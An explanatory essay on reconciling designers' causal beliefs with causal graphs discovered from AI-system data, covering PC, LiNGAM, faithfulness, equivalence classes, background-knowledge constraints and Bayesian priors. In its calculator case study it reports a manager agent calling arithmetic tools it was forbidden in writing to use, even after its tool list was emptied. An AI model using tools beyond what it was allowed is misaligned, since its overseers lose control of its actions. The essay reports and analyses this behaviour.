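# Reconciling expert beliefs with data-driven causal models of AI system behavior

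## What it means for a discovered causal model to contradict the designers

The people who build an AI system have beliefs about what causes what in it, such as which agent hands work to which, which component produces an answer, and which training data leads to which skill. Causal discovery infers cause and effect from data such as logs, measurements or experimental results. Biomedical researchers used its statistical methods long before anyone applied them to language models. A causal model inferred from data sometimes differs from the designers' beliefs, and someone then has to decide which to trust.

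### A calculator made of three agents

*Agentic AI Process Observability* (Fournier, Limonad and David, 2025), from IBM Research, reports such a conflict in a very small system, a calculator built from three AI agents (language models that can take actions such as calling a piece of software). All three agents ran on Llama 3.3 70B but had different written roles. The Decomposer broke a formula into single operations and never calculated. The Calculator carried out the operations, using only five software tools, one for each arithmetic operation and one for parentheses. The Project Manager coordinated the other two by delegating work to them, and the designers forbade it in writing to call the tools.

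They ran the calculator 290 times on one formula, 1 + 2 − 3 × 4 / 5, which uses each arithmetic operation once. Language models can behave differently on the same input, so the repeated runs showed a range of paths the agents could take.

Fournier and colleagues then merged the 290 logs into a single table with one row per tool call, recording the agent, the tool and the time. They treated each pair of agent and tool as an event type, and each run as the case its events belong to. They applied two methods to this table. Process mining, which business analysts use to reconstruct workflows from event logs, produced a map of which calls followed which, and how often. Causal mining produced a graph of which calls depend on which others, with the points where runs diverged marked.

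The process map and the causal graph each revealed behavior nobody had planned. In the process map, the Calculator sometimes called the parentheses tool, although the formula has no parentheses, because the language model had put brackets around parts of it for no evident reason. More surprisingly, the causal graph showed that in most runs the manager called the math tools itself and delegated nothing.

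To find out whether any of this was in the specification, Fournier and colleagues picked one split point. At this point the Calculator has just divided, and the next step is an addition, which the Calculator performs in some runs and the manager in others. They put this rule into words, gave it to Llama 3.3 70B with the specification, and asked the model to find a statement that was equivalent to the rule, implied it or followed from it. A match would mark the split as intended by the designers. The model returned the sentence that sets the order of operations, labeling it as implying the rule. The researchers noticed that this sentence only requires addition to come after division and doesn't specify who adds. They might have criticized the check more strongly, since the same specification bans the manager from using tools and the model's answer did not mention the ban.

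The code also had a gap, because it passed the math tools to the whole crew without giving the manager its own tool list. The obvious fix was to add an empty list, `tools=[]`, to the manager's definition, but the manager still called some tools. It stopped, leaving the Calculator to make all the calls, only after the researchers also rewrote the task and the manager's background story in stricter terms.

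They asked, too, whether they had seen enough runs to trust what they found at the split. Only 122 of the 290 runs passed through it. To estimate the share p of runs that take a given branch, to within a margin of error E, one needs about

n = Z² · p(1 − p) / E²

runs, where Z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For a margin of five percentage points this came to 157, so the study was 35 runs short and its actual margin was 5.66 points. (The figures imply a lopsided split, roughly 88 to 12; an even one would have needed some 385 runs.) Rare branches are more demanding. To be 95% sure of seeing at least once a path that one run in a hundred takes, n must satisfy (1 − 0.01)ⁿ < 0.05, which means more than 298 runs through the split. That is 176 more than they had, and because fewer than half of all runs get that far, it would have taken 418 further runs of the calculator. Fournier and colleagues settled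 for the 5.66 points, on the ground that this was a toy application.

The log has a row for every call, so we can establish that the manager called the addition tool by counting rows, without causal inference. The causal claims are the arrows between calls, and the sample-size arithmetic has no bearing on whether those arrows are right. The designers' picture was partly an instruction and partly an expectation. When the data contradicted it, the designers kept the picture and changed the system. That option isn't available when the question is how a system works rather than how it should work.

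### What an arrow means

A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows run from causes to their direct effects and never form a loop. An arrow from A to B means that if someone set A to a different value from outside and held the other variables in the graph fixed, the distribution of B would change. A missing arrow is a stronger claim, because it means that no such change in A would directly affect B. Here, the designers' graph is the one that people who built or know the system expect to hold, and the discovered graph is the one an algorithm or analysis derives from data.

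Data can bear on such a graph because different arrangements of arrows leave different patterns of independence. Three variables are enough to see how.

*Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a failed web search in which the agent that reports "no results found" usually gets the blame, although the trouble began when another agent wrote too narrow a query. If a vague instruction had caused the narrow query, the events would form the causal chain vague instruction → narrow query → empty result. Vague instructions and empty results would then be correlated across all runs, but not among runs whose queries are equally narrow, because the instruction affects the result only through the query.

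A common cause can make two variables correlate even if neither affects the other. For example, harder tasks lead agents to make more tool calls and to fail more often. Tool calls and failures will then be correlated even if the calls do no harm. The correlation disappears among tasks of equal difficulty.

Selecting on a common effect, by contrast, can make unrelated causes related. Suppose a search fails if the search service is down or the query is bad, and each happens independently in 10% of runs. Across all runs, knowing that the query was bad doesn't change the probability of an outage. Among failed runs, however, the service must have been down if the query was fine, while the chance of an outage is only 10% if the query was bad. The analyst has made the two causes strongly related by selecting only failed runs, an effect statisticians call Berkson's paradox. Anyone who studies an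 archive made up only of failed agent runs is exposed to it.

In symbols, with ⊥ for "is independent of" and a bar for "given":

| Arrangement | X and Y overall | X and Y with Z held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Chain, X → Z → Y | related | X ⊥ Y \| Z |
| Common cause, X ← Z → Y | related | X ⊥ Y \| Z |
| Common effect, X → Z ← Y | X ⊥ Y | related |

The chain and the common cause have the same entries, which will matter shortly.

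### The PC algorithm

The best-known procedure for working backward from independences to arrows is the PC algorithm, which Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour introduced in 1991 and which carries their first initials. It relies on conditional independence tests, statistical tests of whether two variables are still related once the analyst holds others fixed. Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026), in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*, describe its steps, which in plain terms are these:

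1. Draw a line without arrowheads between every pair of variables.
2. For each pair, test whether the two are independent, first with nothing held fixed, then with one neighboring variable held fixed, then with two, and so on. When a test finds independence, erase the line and write down which variables were fixed at the time.
3. Look for places where X and Y both connect to Z but not to each other. If Z is missing from the note made when the line between X and Y went, Z must be a common effect, so draw X → Z ← Y.
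4. Give an arrowhead to any remaining line for which one direction would create a loop or a common effect that step 3 did not find. Leave the rest undirected.

With a fourth variable added to the search example, PC can recover every arrow from passive observation. The new variable is whether the system escalates to a human, which it sometimes does after a failed search. The outage and the bad query are independent with nothing held fixed, so PC removes the line between them and records an empty note. Outage and escalation are related, but not among runs with the same search outcome, so PC removes their line too and records "failure" in the note. It does the same for bad query and escalation. The three remaining lines connect failure to each of the other variables. Because failure is missing from the first note, the outage and the bad query must both point into it. The last arrow must then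 run from failure to escalation, because the reverse would make failure a common effect of outage and escalation, which the second note rules out.

The number of tests PC runs can grow exponentially with the number of neighbors a variable has, so PC is impractical for dense graphs, and an early mistake carries through to later steps. The calculator study used a different method. *The WHY in Business Processes* (Fournier, Limonad and colleagues, 2023) had adapted an algorithm called LiNGAM to the timestamps in event logs. An arrow from A to B in the resulting graphs means that when B runs depends on when A runs, which is narrower than what most readers would take from an arrow between two agents. LiNGAM assumes that each variable is a linear function of its causes plus noise that is not normally distributed. Under that assumption, it can find the direction of an arrow by predicting B from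 A and A from B, because the leftover error is independent of the predictor only when the predictor is the cause.

*The WHY in Business Processes* (David, Fournier and colleagues, 2025), a sequel under the same main title, later added the split points. Its method applies discovery separately to groups of runs that contain the same activities, then joins the results. Where the groups differ, it inserts a gateway: "XOR" if exactly one of several activities follows, "OR" if at least one does, and "AND" if all do. Before the search starts, it also forbids an arrow from B to A if B comes before A in no more than a chosen small share of runs. The calculator's discovered graph was therefore built from the beginning using the background knowledge that effects do not precede causes.

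### What discovery takes for granted

Averin and colleagues list four assumptions that PC needs. One of them, the causal Markov condition, requires that once a variable's direct causes are known, only its own effects carry further information about it. Reading independences off a graph depends on this condition.

Faithfulness is the converse assumption that every independence in the data comes from the graph, and none from effects that happen to cancel. Averin and colleagues give a case where effects do cancel. X raises Y by α per unit, Y raises Z by β per unit, and X also directly lowers Z by αβ per unit. In equations, Y = αX + ε₁ and Z = βY − αβX + ε₂, where the ε terms are independent noise. Substituting the first equation into the second eliminates X, leaving Z = βε₁ + ε₂. X has two causal routes to Z but no correlation with it, so PC will remove the edge between them. Such cancellation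 can arise by design, because engineers build compensating mechanisms, and a safeguard that offsets a risk well will make the risk look harmless in the logs.

With finite data, even near-cancellation can mislead PC. *Algebraic Statistics in Practice* (2019) describes the stronger condition that PC then requires, which is that the dependences it has to detect stay above a threshold of the order √(log p / n) for p variables and n samples. With 20 variables and 290 runs, that threshold would be a correlation of about 0.1, so PC may well miss weaker links. Some of the errors are avoidable. Ramsey and Spirtes (2012), in *Adjacency-Faithfulness and Conservative Causal Inference*, split faithfulness into a part about which variables connect and a part about which way the arrows point, and showed that data can test the second if the first holds. Their cautious version of PC runs that test and leaves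 out an arrowhead where the test fails. In simulations it drew significantly fewer false arrowheads than PC.

The third assumption is that there is no hidden common cause, an unmeasured variable that influences two measured ones and makes them look directly linked. This is hard to believe for AI agents. Ma and colleagues name several candidates in the logs of multi-agent systems. Task complexity and the agents' settings can be measured, but fluctuations in outside services and shifts in how the agents work together usually go unrecorded. Another candidate could be the plan a language model settles on before its first tool call, which may determine several later calls at once. A related algorithm, FCI, allows for hidden common causes, but it requires many more tests and leaves more of the causal relationships in the graph undetermined.

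A common cause can mislead even when it is recorded in the log. Fournier and colleagues (2023) describe a loan process in which acceptance triggers both an email to the client and the archiving of the file. Archiving takes longer, so it tends to finish later, and a process-mining tool may draw acceptance → email → archive. A manager who reads the arrows as causal will try to speed up archiving by sending emails faster, which will have no effect on archiving.

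The last assumption is that the tests give correct results. A test that misses an independence leaves a false line in the graph. Missing a dependence removes a true line, and can also corrupt the notes used in step 3, making arrowheads elsewhere wrong. Averin and colleagues consider this the most fragile of the four assumptions in practice. It is also the one analysts can do the most about, by choosing a suitable test and collecting more data.

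### Several graphs, one set of data

Even if all four assumptions hold and the data are unlimited, PC may correctly leave some lines undirected. As the table above shows, X → Z → Y, X ← Z ← Y and X ← Z → Y imply exactly the same independence, so no test on passive observations can separate them. Two graphs are equivalent, and belong to the same class, when they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same common effects of unconnected causes. If three variables all connect to each other, there are six possible graphs, and passive observations cannot distinguish them.

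Some apparent conflicts are only differences between equivalent graphs. If the designers believe X → Z → Y and PC returns X — Z — Y, the result is consistent with their belief. If software then picks one member of the equivalence class and prints X ← Z ← Y, the reversed arrows come from the software's choice, not from the data. Telling equivalent graphs apart requires either a further assumption, such as LiNGAM's about noise, or an intervention, which means setting a variable from outside and watching what changes. A simple baseline program in the *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (2026) uses an intervention. It runs PC, picks the variable with the most undirected lines, sets it well above its average, and uses any shift in the neighbors' averages to decide which way the arrows go.

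### Where researchers build such graphs for AI

Logs of deployed systems, as in the calculator case, are the most accessible source. *AgentTrace* (Wang, 2026) reconstructs a causal graph from the execution logs of several cooperating agents and traces backward from an error to its likely origin. Ma and colleagues apply conditional independence tests to records of failed runs for the same purpose. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) treats this as a growing line of research and notes that AgentTrace builds its graph from the order of events, the messages between agents and the flow of data. Such links show that one step could have influenced another, but don't establish that it did.

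Every connection inside a neural network is known exactly, but the complete causal graph is too detailed to be useful. Researchers therefore look for a few larger variables that explain the behavior. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses as its variables the reasoning steps that some models carry out in internal vectors instead of written words, and estimates by intervention which steps influence which. Other researchers look for circuits (subsets of components that produce a given behavior), often by copying internal values from one run into another.

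Training choices are the third place where a discovered model can contradict the designers, and the most expensive to experiment on, since a clean experiment may require retraining a model from scratch. In *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) instead analysed the scores of more than 1,500 existing language models on six benchmarks. They controlled for the base model from which each had been fine-tuned, because a strong base raises every score and so acts as a common cause. The scores fitted well with a three-variable graph in which general problem-solving leads to instruction-following, which leads to mathematical reasoning. To test the second link, they fine-tuned three models on about 500 instruction-following examples, and scores on hard mathematics problems rose. A developer who had attributed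 such gains to better mathematics would have reason to reconsider.

### The forms a conflict can take

The discovered graph may contain an arrow the designers left out. The manager's arithmetic is an example, and in that case the behavior was undeniable from the log. In general, more ordinary explanations for an extra arrow have to be ruled out first, mainly a hidden common cause or a mistaken test result.

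The discovered model may also lack an arrow the designers expected. In *Agent Behavior Mining*, Vu, Körner and colleagues (2026) at the software company SAP compared 371 runs of a simulated coffee shop, staffed by four agents, with the shop's specification. The agent taking orders left out the step that calculates the total, and the barista agent skipped its estimate of preparation time. In one set of similar orders, the barista made the estimate in 13 runs and skipped it in 4, so a designer who expected the estimate to govern what came next would have been wrong about those 4. The runs came from a workshop where some failures were induced on purpose, so they are weak evidence of how often real agents skip steps. An arrow can also easily go missing by accident, because effects cancel out, there are too few runs, or a setting never varied during logging.

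When a discovered graph reverses arrows in the designers' graph, the first step is to check whether the two graphs are equivalent. Reversed arrows can also come from a convention. Ma and colleagues build their blame graph by reversing every arrow in the data-flow graph. Yet in their example, a collecting agent passes bad data to an analyzing agent and the analysis fails, so the fault travels in the same direction as the data. An engineer who objected to the reversed arrows would be objecting to a definition, and more logs wouldn't resolve that.

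The language model in *CauScientist* (2026) can revise a causal graph in these three ways, by adding, deleting or reversing an arrow. But the designers' model and the discovered one may use different variables, and then editing the arrows can't reconcile them. When Jin and colleagues added two more base models to their analysis, the variable they had called general problem-solving became a trade-off between general reasoning and instruction-following, which also changed the meaning of the arrow leading out of it. The link from instruction-following to mathematics was more stable. The choice of variables can also hide a breach. In the calculator example, if the researchers had used the tool alone as the event type, the manager's additions and the Calculator's would have merged into a single variable, and the graph would have shown no breach.

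There are four main views on how to resolve a conflict that remains after such checks. The first holds that designers know some things about their own system for certain, and that the search should consider only graphs consistent with that knowledge. The second expresses both beliefs and data as probabilities and weights each by the strength of its evidence. The third resolves the conflict using the data and treats expert beliefs only as suggestions, much as *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* (2026) would keep the suggestions of AI assistants outside the formal core of discovery. The fourth holds that beliefs and logs are not enough to resolve the conflict, so somebody has to intervene on the system and see what changes.

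## The view that designers' knowledge should constrain the search

On this view, whatever the designers know for certain about their system should be a hard constraint on the search, one the algorithm must satisfy however much data contradicts it. The algorithm then uses the data to settle whatever the designers have left open.

### Why the data need help

The case for using designers' knowledge is clearest when candidate graphs are equivalent. Bonilla, Zhao and Steinberg (2026) write of such graphs in *Causal Preference Elicitation*, "Data alone can't tell them apart." A designer can often distinguish them by knowing how the system works. If one variable is a user's instruction and another is the search query that an agent writes in response, the arrow between them must run from the instruction to the query.

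Real samples are also small, so the tests make mistakes and leave more lines undirected than they should. In *Knowledge-Informed Local Causal Discovery of Optimal Adjustment Sets*, Ahn, Leite and colleagues (2026) point to biology, where a network may have hundreds of variables and no more observations than variables. They searched a well-known dataset on protein signaling for adjustment sets, the variables an analyst must hold fixed so that the remaining association between a cause and an outcome equals the causal effect. An algorithm that used only the data found no valid adjustment set. Their extended version, which was also given some arrows that biologists already knew, could identify effects. They assumed that every supplied arrow was correct, reasoning that curated knowledge in mature fields is more often incomplete than wrong.

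The designers of an AI system have a further advantage because much of the system is ordinary software. They can read the code to see which step runs first, which component receives each output, and which files each agent has permission to open. Letting an algorithm propose that a later step caused an earlier one, and then debating the proposal, would waste everyone's time.

### The practice in epidemiology

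Epidemiologists have no source code to consult, yet they usually draw their causal graphs from theory. Tennant, Murray and colleagues (2020) explain in *Use of directed acyclic graphs (DAGs) to identify confounders* that nobody can know the true process behind the data, so "it must be postulated from expert knowledge, relevant theory and plausible assumptions". *Tutorial on directed acyclic graphs* (Digitale, Martin and Glymour, 2021) likewise describes the graphs as depicting prior knowledge about biological and behavioral systems. Epidemiologists then use the data to estimate how large an effect is.

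Tennant and colleagues reviewed 234 health studies that used such graphs. Of these, 144 made a graph available, with a median of 12 variables and 29 arrows. Only eight of the 144 cited any evidence for an arrow. Missing arrows imply independences that a researcher can test, but none of the 234 studies reported checking its graph against its data. The reviewers suspected that some researchers didn't know about such tests and that others worried about fitting the graph too closely to one dataset.

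They also recommended drawing an arrow between any two variables unless there is a good reason to leave it out. Software engineers can often defend the claim that one variable has no direct effect on another, while epidemiologists seldom can. This makes the case for constraints stronger in AI than in epidemiology, the field that relies most on expert graphs.

Some medical researchers run the algorithms first and have an expert correct the result. In *Structural Causal Model with Expert Augmented Knowledge* (2020), a study of oxygen therapy in intensive care, several algorithms voted on each arrow and a critical care physician then reviewed the resulting graph. The physician added 16 arrows, removed 10 and reversed 14. The algorithms may have done badly on hospital records, or the physician may have overruled them too readily, but there is no way to tell without a known true graph. *Towards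 Complete Causal Explanation with Expert Knowledge* (2024) lists other applications of expert-guided discovery, including childhood obesity, diabetes, Alzheimer's disease, recovery from surgery and the abundance of bird species.

### Ways to write the knowledge down

A required arrow states that X directly affects Y. Suppose a support system scores how relevant its search results are, and ordinary code sends every low-scoring question to a human. The code computes the route from the score, so the designers can require score → route. *Integrating Background Knowledge for Scalable Causal Discovery* (Schubert, Aslanidis and colleagues, 2026) also allows a weaker statement, that X and Y are directly connected, in an unknown direction. This would suit a designer who is sure that two measurements are directly linked but cannot say which one affects the other.

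A forbidden arrow rules out a direct effect, in one direction or both. If an agent has no permission to read the customer database, its contents cannot directly affect what the agent writes. The constraint still allows an indirect effect, since a second agent that does have permission may pass the contents on.

Tiers are ordered groups of variables. Arrows may run within a tier or forward to a later one, but never back. The idea comes from studies that follow the same people over many years, where a disease at sixty cannot affect schooling at ten. For a language model, the first tier might hold choices about pretraining data, the second the settings for fine-tuning, and the third the benchmark scores. With four variables in each tier there are 66 pairs of variables, and the tiers fix the direction of any arrow between 48 of them, though they don't imply that any of those arrows exists. Tiers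 also reduce the computation the search needs, since an algorithm can skip tests that hold later variables fixed when testing for links between earlier ones.

When an agent works in a loop, a total such as "number of tool calls" builds up over the whole run, so it has no single place in the order of events. The designers would have to split it into one variable per step before they could assign tiers.

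An ancestor constraint states that X affects Y, directly or indirectly. If a team randomly assigns two versions of a system prompt (the standing instructions to a model) and finds that the model refuses more requests under one of them, the team knows that the system prompt is an ancestor of refusals, but not whether its effect passes through another variable, such as the model's choice of tools. According to Schubert and colleagues, an algorithm can infer from this that any direct connection between the system prompt and refusals must run from prompt to refusal. If neither of two variables is an ancestor of the other, they have no direct connection.

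However, a graph made of arrows and undirected lines loses some of the constraint's content. If every route from X to Y leaves X through A or B, the constraint means that at least one of X → A and X → B is true, but the graph has no way to record "at least one".

These kinds of knowledge differ in usefulness. *Evaluation of Induced Expert Knowledge in Causal Structure Learning by NOTEARS* (2023) compared them for NOTEARS, an algorithm that finds a graph by numerical optimization. Knowing that an arrow exists raised the share of true arrows recovered by 2.4 percentage points on average, while knowing that an arrow is absent lowered it by 0.7. This is a problem for designers, because code is better evidence that an arrow is absent than that one exists. If the code has no route from one component to another, the first has no direct effect on the second. But even when a route leads into a language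 model, what arrives may not affect the model's output.

### How one known arrow spreads

A single constraint can settle the direction of many other lines. Christopher Meek published the rules for this in 1995, and Ahn and colleagues apply them every time their algorithm orients a line. Meek's rules specify the last step of the PC algorithm, which excludes loops and any common effect that the tests have not found.

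1. If A → B and B — C, and no line connects A and C, then B → C. Otherwise B would be a common effect of A and C.
2. If A → B → C and A — C, then A → C. Otherwise there would be a loop.
3. Suppose A has undirected lines to B, C and D, that C → B and D → B, and that no line connects C and D. Then A → B. If B → A were true, rule 2 would force C → A and D → A, and A would be a common effect of C and D.
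4. Suppose A — B, A — D and D → C → B, that some line connects A and C, and that none connects B and D. Then A → B. If B → A were true, rule 1 would force A → D, which closes the loop A → D → C → B → A.

The fourth rule exists for knowledge that comes from outside the data. Ahn and colleagues note that programmers often leave this rule out. Their software may then fail to orient some lines that it could have oriented.

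To see the rules at work, take the failed web search again, and suppose this time that the tests leave a chain of four variables:

vague instruction — narrow query — empty result — escalation to a human

Four graphs fit this pattern, because the chain can start at any one of the four variables and run outward from there. How many of them the designers' knowledge rules out depends on which arrow it fixes. The designers know that the instruction comes before the query. With that arrow in place, rule 1 orients the next line and then the one after it, leaving a single graph. If they had known only that escalation follows the empty result, the rules would have oriented nothing else, and three graphs would remain.

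False knowledge spreads in the same way. If someone wrongly required escalation → empty result, rule 1 would reverse the entire chain and make the escalation the root cause of the user's instruction. The model would still pass every independence test, because the reversed chain implies the same independences as the true one.

### Software that gets true knowledge wrong

In July 2026, Schubert and colleagues reported that popular software packages can return a false graph even when the designers' knowledge is true and every test is correct. The error comes from how the packages' search handles an arrow that is known to be absent.

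Suppose the truth is X → Y → Z, and the designers correctly state that no direct arrow connects X and Z. The packages pcalg, for R, and causal-learn, for Python, then remove the line between X and Z at the start and skip the test for it. But to decide whether Y is a common effect, the PC algorithm needs a record of which variables were held fixed when X and Z tested as independent. Because the test was skipped, that record is empty. The software treats the empty record as if X and Z had been found independent with nothing held fixed, so it draws X → Y ← Z. The correct output is X — Y — Z, with neither line directed, and the arrow from Z to Y is wrong.

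A third package, tetrad, draws no arrowheads where a note is missing, so it avoids this error but also misses real common effects there. A fourth, pgmpy, crashes if the user asks it to apply the knowledge during the search, and gives the correct graph otherwise.

Schubert and colleagues' corrected version, PC-BK, postpones the test for known missing arrows instead of skipping it. It first tests all the pairs about which the designers have stated nothing. This thins out the graph, so PC-BK has fewer candidates to try when it returns to the known missing arrows and looks for variables that separate each pair. If it finds none, it keeps the line, even though this contradicts the designers. PC-BK also saves tests on pairs that the designers know to be connected, and it never holds a variable fixed if the designers' knowledge rules it out as a cause of the variable under test. The researchers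 proved that with true knowledge and error-free tests, PC-BK orients every line that the data and the knowledge together determine, and no others.

They compared this with the older, safe practice of running PC without any knowledge and applying the constraints afterwards. On simulated systems of 1,000 variables, the main gain was fewer tests and shorter running times, while estimates of causal effects were mostly about as accurate either way. On a benchmark network of 107 variables, ordinary PC took prohibitively long without background knowledge, and some knowledge made the search feasible. In the comparison with the existing packages, supplying more true knowledge made the packages' graphs less accurate in most settings, even with perfect tests.

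If a safety team enters a correct constraint and gets back a graph it cannot believe, it should first rerun the search without constraints and add them at the end. It might also reasonably suspect its data or its own beliefs.

### What false constraints do

The main objection to this view is that designers are sometimes certain and wrong. *From Guess2Graph* (Hiremath, Janzing and colleagues, 2025) shows how bad the result can be with a four-variable example. One variable, x₁, causes the other three, which have no effect on each other. In an agent system, x₁ might be task difficulty, and the other three might be the number of tool calls, the length of the final answer and whether the run fails.

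With unlimited data, PC on its own removes the lines among the three effects by holding difficulty fixed, and keeps only the three true lines, which connect difficulty to each effect.

Suppose an expert insists that difficulty (x₁) has no connection to any other variable, perhaps because the designers built the system to treat all tasks alike. PC then erases the three true lines from difficulty. Tool calls and failures are still related, and only holding difficulty fixed would make that relation disappear. But PC holds fixed only variables that still have a line to one of the pair, and difficulty has no lines left. PC therefore never runs the test that would remove the false line between tool calls and failures, so that line stays, as do the other two false lines.

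| Pair | True graph | PC alone | PC with the false constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂, x₃ or x₄ (three pairs) | connected | connected | not connected |
| x₂, x₃ and x₄ with each other (three pairs) | not connected | not connected | connected |

The result is wrong about all six pairs. Hiremath and colleagues call this unbounded error, since the expert's advice can make the result arbitrarily worse than no advice, and more data won't correct it. This happens because discovery algorithms use the results of early steps to choose later ones, so a false constraint at the start also causes errors in parts of the graph the expert never mentioned.

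PC-BK would limit the damage but not prevent it. It would find nothing that separates difficulty from its three effects, so it would keep those lines, but it would not hold difficulty fixed when testing the other pairs. It would therefore connect all six pairs, three of them correctly. The designers could at least notice that the software had kept three lines they had forbidden.

One disastrous constraint on four variables is a worst case, and ordinary errors do less harm. When Schubert and colleagues corrupted a tenth of the known connections and directions, and a twentieth of the known missing arrows, most of the algorithms they tried got worse gradually. But at a constant error rate, more knowledge still led to more false arrows and generally poorer estimates of causal effects. Hiremath and colleagues conclude that an expert's guesses should decide only the order in which an algorithm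 runs its tests.

### Keeping the expert but testing the graph

Someone who wants experts to make the final decision can reply that the problem is applying the constraints without checking them. In *Expert-In-The-Loop Causal Discovery*, Ankan and Textor (2025) object that discovery algorithms tend to produce graphs that contradict domain knowledge. In their method, the expert builds the graph and tests show where it doesn't fit the data. Textor also co-authored the review that found no health study that checked its graph.

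In each round of revision, the method tests the independences implied by the current graph against the data. If two unconnected variables remain related where the graph implies independence, an arrow is probably missing. If two connected variables are independent given the others, their arrow is probably unnecessary. The method ranks the missing arrows by how much each would improve the fit of the whole model, so that the expert can address the worst failures first. The expert then chooses the direction of each new arrow and can remove arrows that the data do not support.

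In Hiremath and colleagues' example, this would expose the false constraint in the first round. A graph in which task difficulty has no connections implies that difficulty is unrelated to tool calls, and a simple test would contradict that. The expert could still refuse to add the arrow, but the failed test would be visible.

In simulations, Ankan and Textor found that their method began to outperform purely data-driven discovery once the expert chose the right direction for a new arrow at least two-thirds of the time, compared with half the time for guessing. They also built a graphical interface for human experts and, as a proof of concept, used a large language model in place of the expert.

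People who can look up the answer in their own code should easily get two out of three right. But the tests cannot detect a wrong direction inside an equivalence class, such as the reversed chain that began with an escalation, so the directions of those arrows depend entirely on the expert. More elaborate methods also depend on the expert. *Expert-Aided Causal Discovery of Ancestral Graphs* (da Silva, 2023) proves that a method that questions an expert will arrive at the true graph if the answers are accurate enough.

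### What code enforces and what a model has learned

How safe a constraint is therefore depends on what makes it true. Some facts about an AI system hold whatever its model has learned. In a standard language model, the layers run in a fixed order, and the computation for each word can use only that word and the ones before it. A researcher who studies the model's internals can turn these facts into tiers that training cannot invalidate, as long as each variable belongs to one layer and one position in the text. Similarly, if the operating system blocks an agent from opening a file, that constraint holds regardless of training.

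Training determined which earlier words the model relies on, and nobody recorded the result. "The model answers from the retrieved document" and "the written reasoning produces the answer" are beliefs about this reliance. The code guarantees that the document reaches the model, so an arrow from document to answer is possible, but it doesn't guarantee that the model uses the document instead of what it memorized in training. A designer who requires this arrow assumes what the causal discovery was supposed to find out.

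Designers can easily mistake a written instruction for a valid constraint. The designers of the three-agent calculator had banned the manager from using the math tools, and they might have thought this justified entering the ban as a constraint. But the ban was only an instruction in a prompt, which a language model may disobey. The constraint would have isolated the variables for the manager's tool calls, like x₁ in the example of Hiremath and colleagues. The log would still have contained the calls, but the causal graph could not have shown their causes or effects.

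## The view that belief and data should be weighed by probability

On the Bayesian view, the designer should state how likely the calculator's ban is to be right, because entering it as a constraint would claim certainty about something that is only likely. Strong data can then overturn the belief, but weak data will barely change it if it is well founded.

### From arrows to graphs

Bayes' theorem gives the probability of a causal graph G once the data D are in:

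P(G | D) ∝ P(G) × P(D | G)

The prior, P(G), is the probability of the graph before seeing the data. The likelihood, P(D | G), is the probability of the data if the graph is right, averaged over the possible strengths of its arrows. Each graph's posterior probability is its prior times its likelihood, rescaled so that the posteriors of all the graphs sum to one. A hard constraint is an extreme prior that gives zero probability to every graph that breaks it, so those graphs also have zero posterior probability, whatever the data.

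The number of possible graphs grows too quickly for experts to assign a prior probability to each one. Three variables allow 25 graphs without loops, four allow 543, and twenty allow more than 10⁷². Researchers therefore ask experts about one arrow at a time. If an expert gives an arrow probability p, each graph gets a factor of p if it contains the arrow and 1 − p if it doesn't. The analyst multiplies each graph's factors for all possible arrows, sets graphs with loops to zero, and rescales the rest so that they sum to one.

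Suppose a language model answers multiple-choice questions, and the two variables are the option its written reasoning favors and the option it settles on internally. The designers think there is a 60% chance that the reasoning shapes the choice and a 30% chance that the choice shapes the reasoning, which would make the reasoning a rationalization. The data then show a correlation that is ten times as probable if one variable causes the other as it is if neither does.

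| Graph | Product | Prior | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| reasoning → choice | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| choice → reasoning | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| no arrow | 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| both arrows (a loop) | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | 0 | 0 |

The designers gave the first arrow a probability of 0.6, but its prior comes out at 0.51 because ruling out the loop takes probability away from both arrows. The data make the graph with no arrow improbable, but they leave the odds between the two directions at the designers' 3.5 to 1 because the two graphs are equivalent. Mayo (1996) points out in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes* that evidence implied by both of two hypotheses cannot change a Bayesian's preference between them. Data can revise a prior of this kind only where they can distinguish the graphs, so however many answers the team collects, the probability that the reasoning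 shapes the choice cannot rise above 0.78.

### Asking the expert for a number

*Incorporating Expert Knowledge into Bayesian Causal Discovery* (Björkman, Loría and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that collects such probabilities during the search. The algorithm first learns a rough distribution over graphs from the data alone. It then simulates possible expert answers about each arrow and selects the questions expected to reduce uncertainty most. This saves the expert a great deal of work, since 20 variables have 380 possible arrows. The expert answers each question with a number from 0 to 1. An answer of exactly 0 or 1 becomes a hard constraint, anything in between goes into the prior, and the search resumes.

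The analyst still has to decide how much an answer of 0.9 should count. Björkman and colleagues translate it into imaginary experiments. They suppose that the expert began undecided, with a belief that a Beta distribution describes. (This is a standard way to express uncertainty about a proportion. Here both of its parameters equal α, and a larger α makes the belief harder to move.) The expert then ran n flawless experiments, all of which confirmed the arrow, and ended up at the stated probability ψ. The number of experiments that would have this effect is

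n = (2ψ − 1)(α − 1) / (1 − ψ)

rounded down. With α = 10, the value in their simulations, an answer of 0.9 counts as 72 experiments and an answer of 0.6 as only 4. In their study of breast cancer records they set α to 1,000, and there the same 0.9 counts as 7,992. The expert has said nothing different. The analyst, by choosing α, decides how much data it takes to overrule the expert.

The algorithm softens this by keeping many candidate graphs at once and applying each answer to only some of them. An answer of 0.9 influences about nine candidates in ten, and the others develop without it.

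Björkman and colleagues simulated all their experts. The usual one gave answers averaging 0.9 for arrows that existed and 0.1 for arrows that did not. Graphs improved as the algorithm asked more questions, and questions it chose helped more than random ones. With 20 variables, asking 100 random questions cut the average number of errors (arrows to add, remove or reverse) from 51 to 38 on one type of graph and from 34 to 25 on another. When the expert's answers were no better than a coin toss, giving them more weight made the graphs worse.

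They also compared their method with one that rounds every answer to yes or no and enforces it. The rounding method's errors fell from 59 to 51 on the first type of graph and from 83 to 55 on the second, but it still made more errors than their method on both. They conclude that rounding discards useful nuance. However, the two algorithms already differed before the first question, and on the second type of graph the enforced answers removed 28 errors while the soft answers removed 9. The comparison shows that their method is better as a whole, but not how much of the improvement comes from the soft answers.

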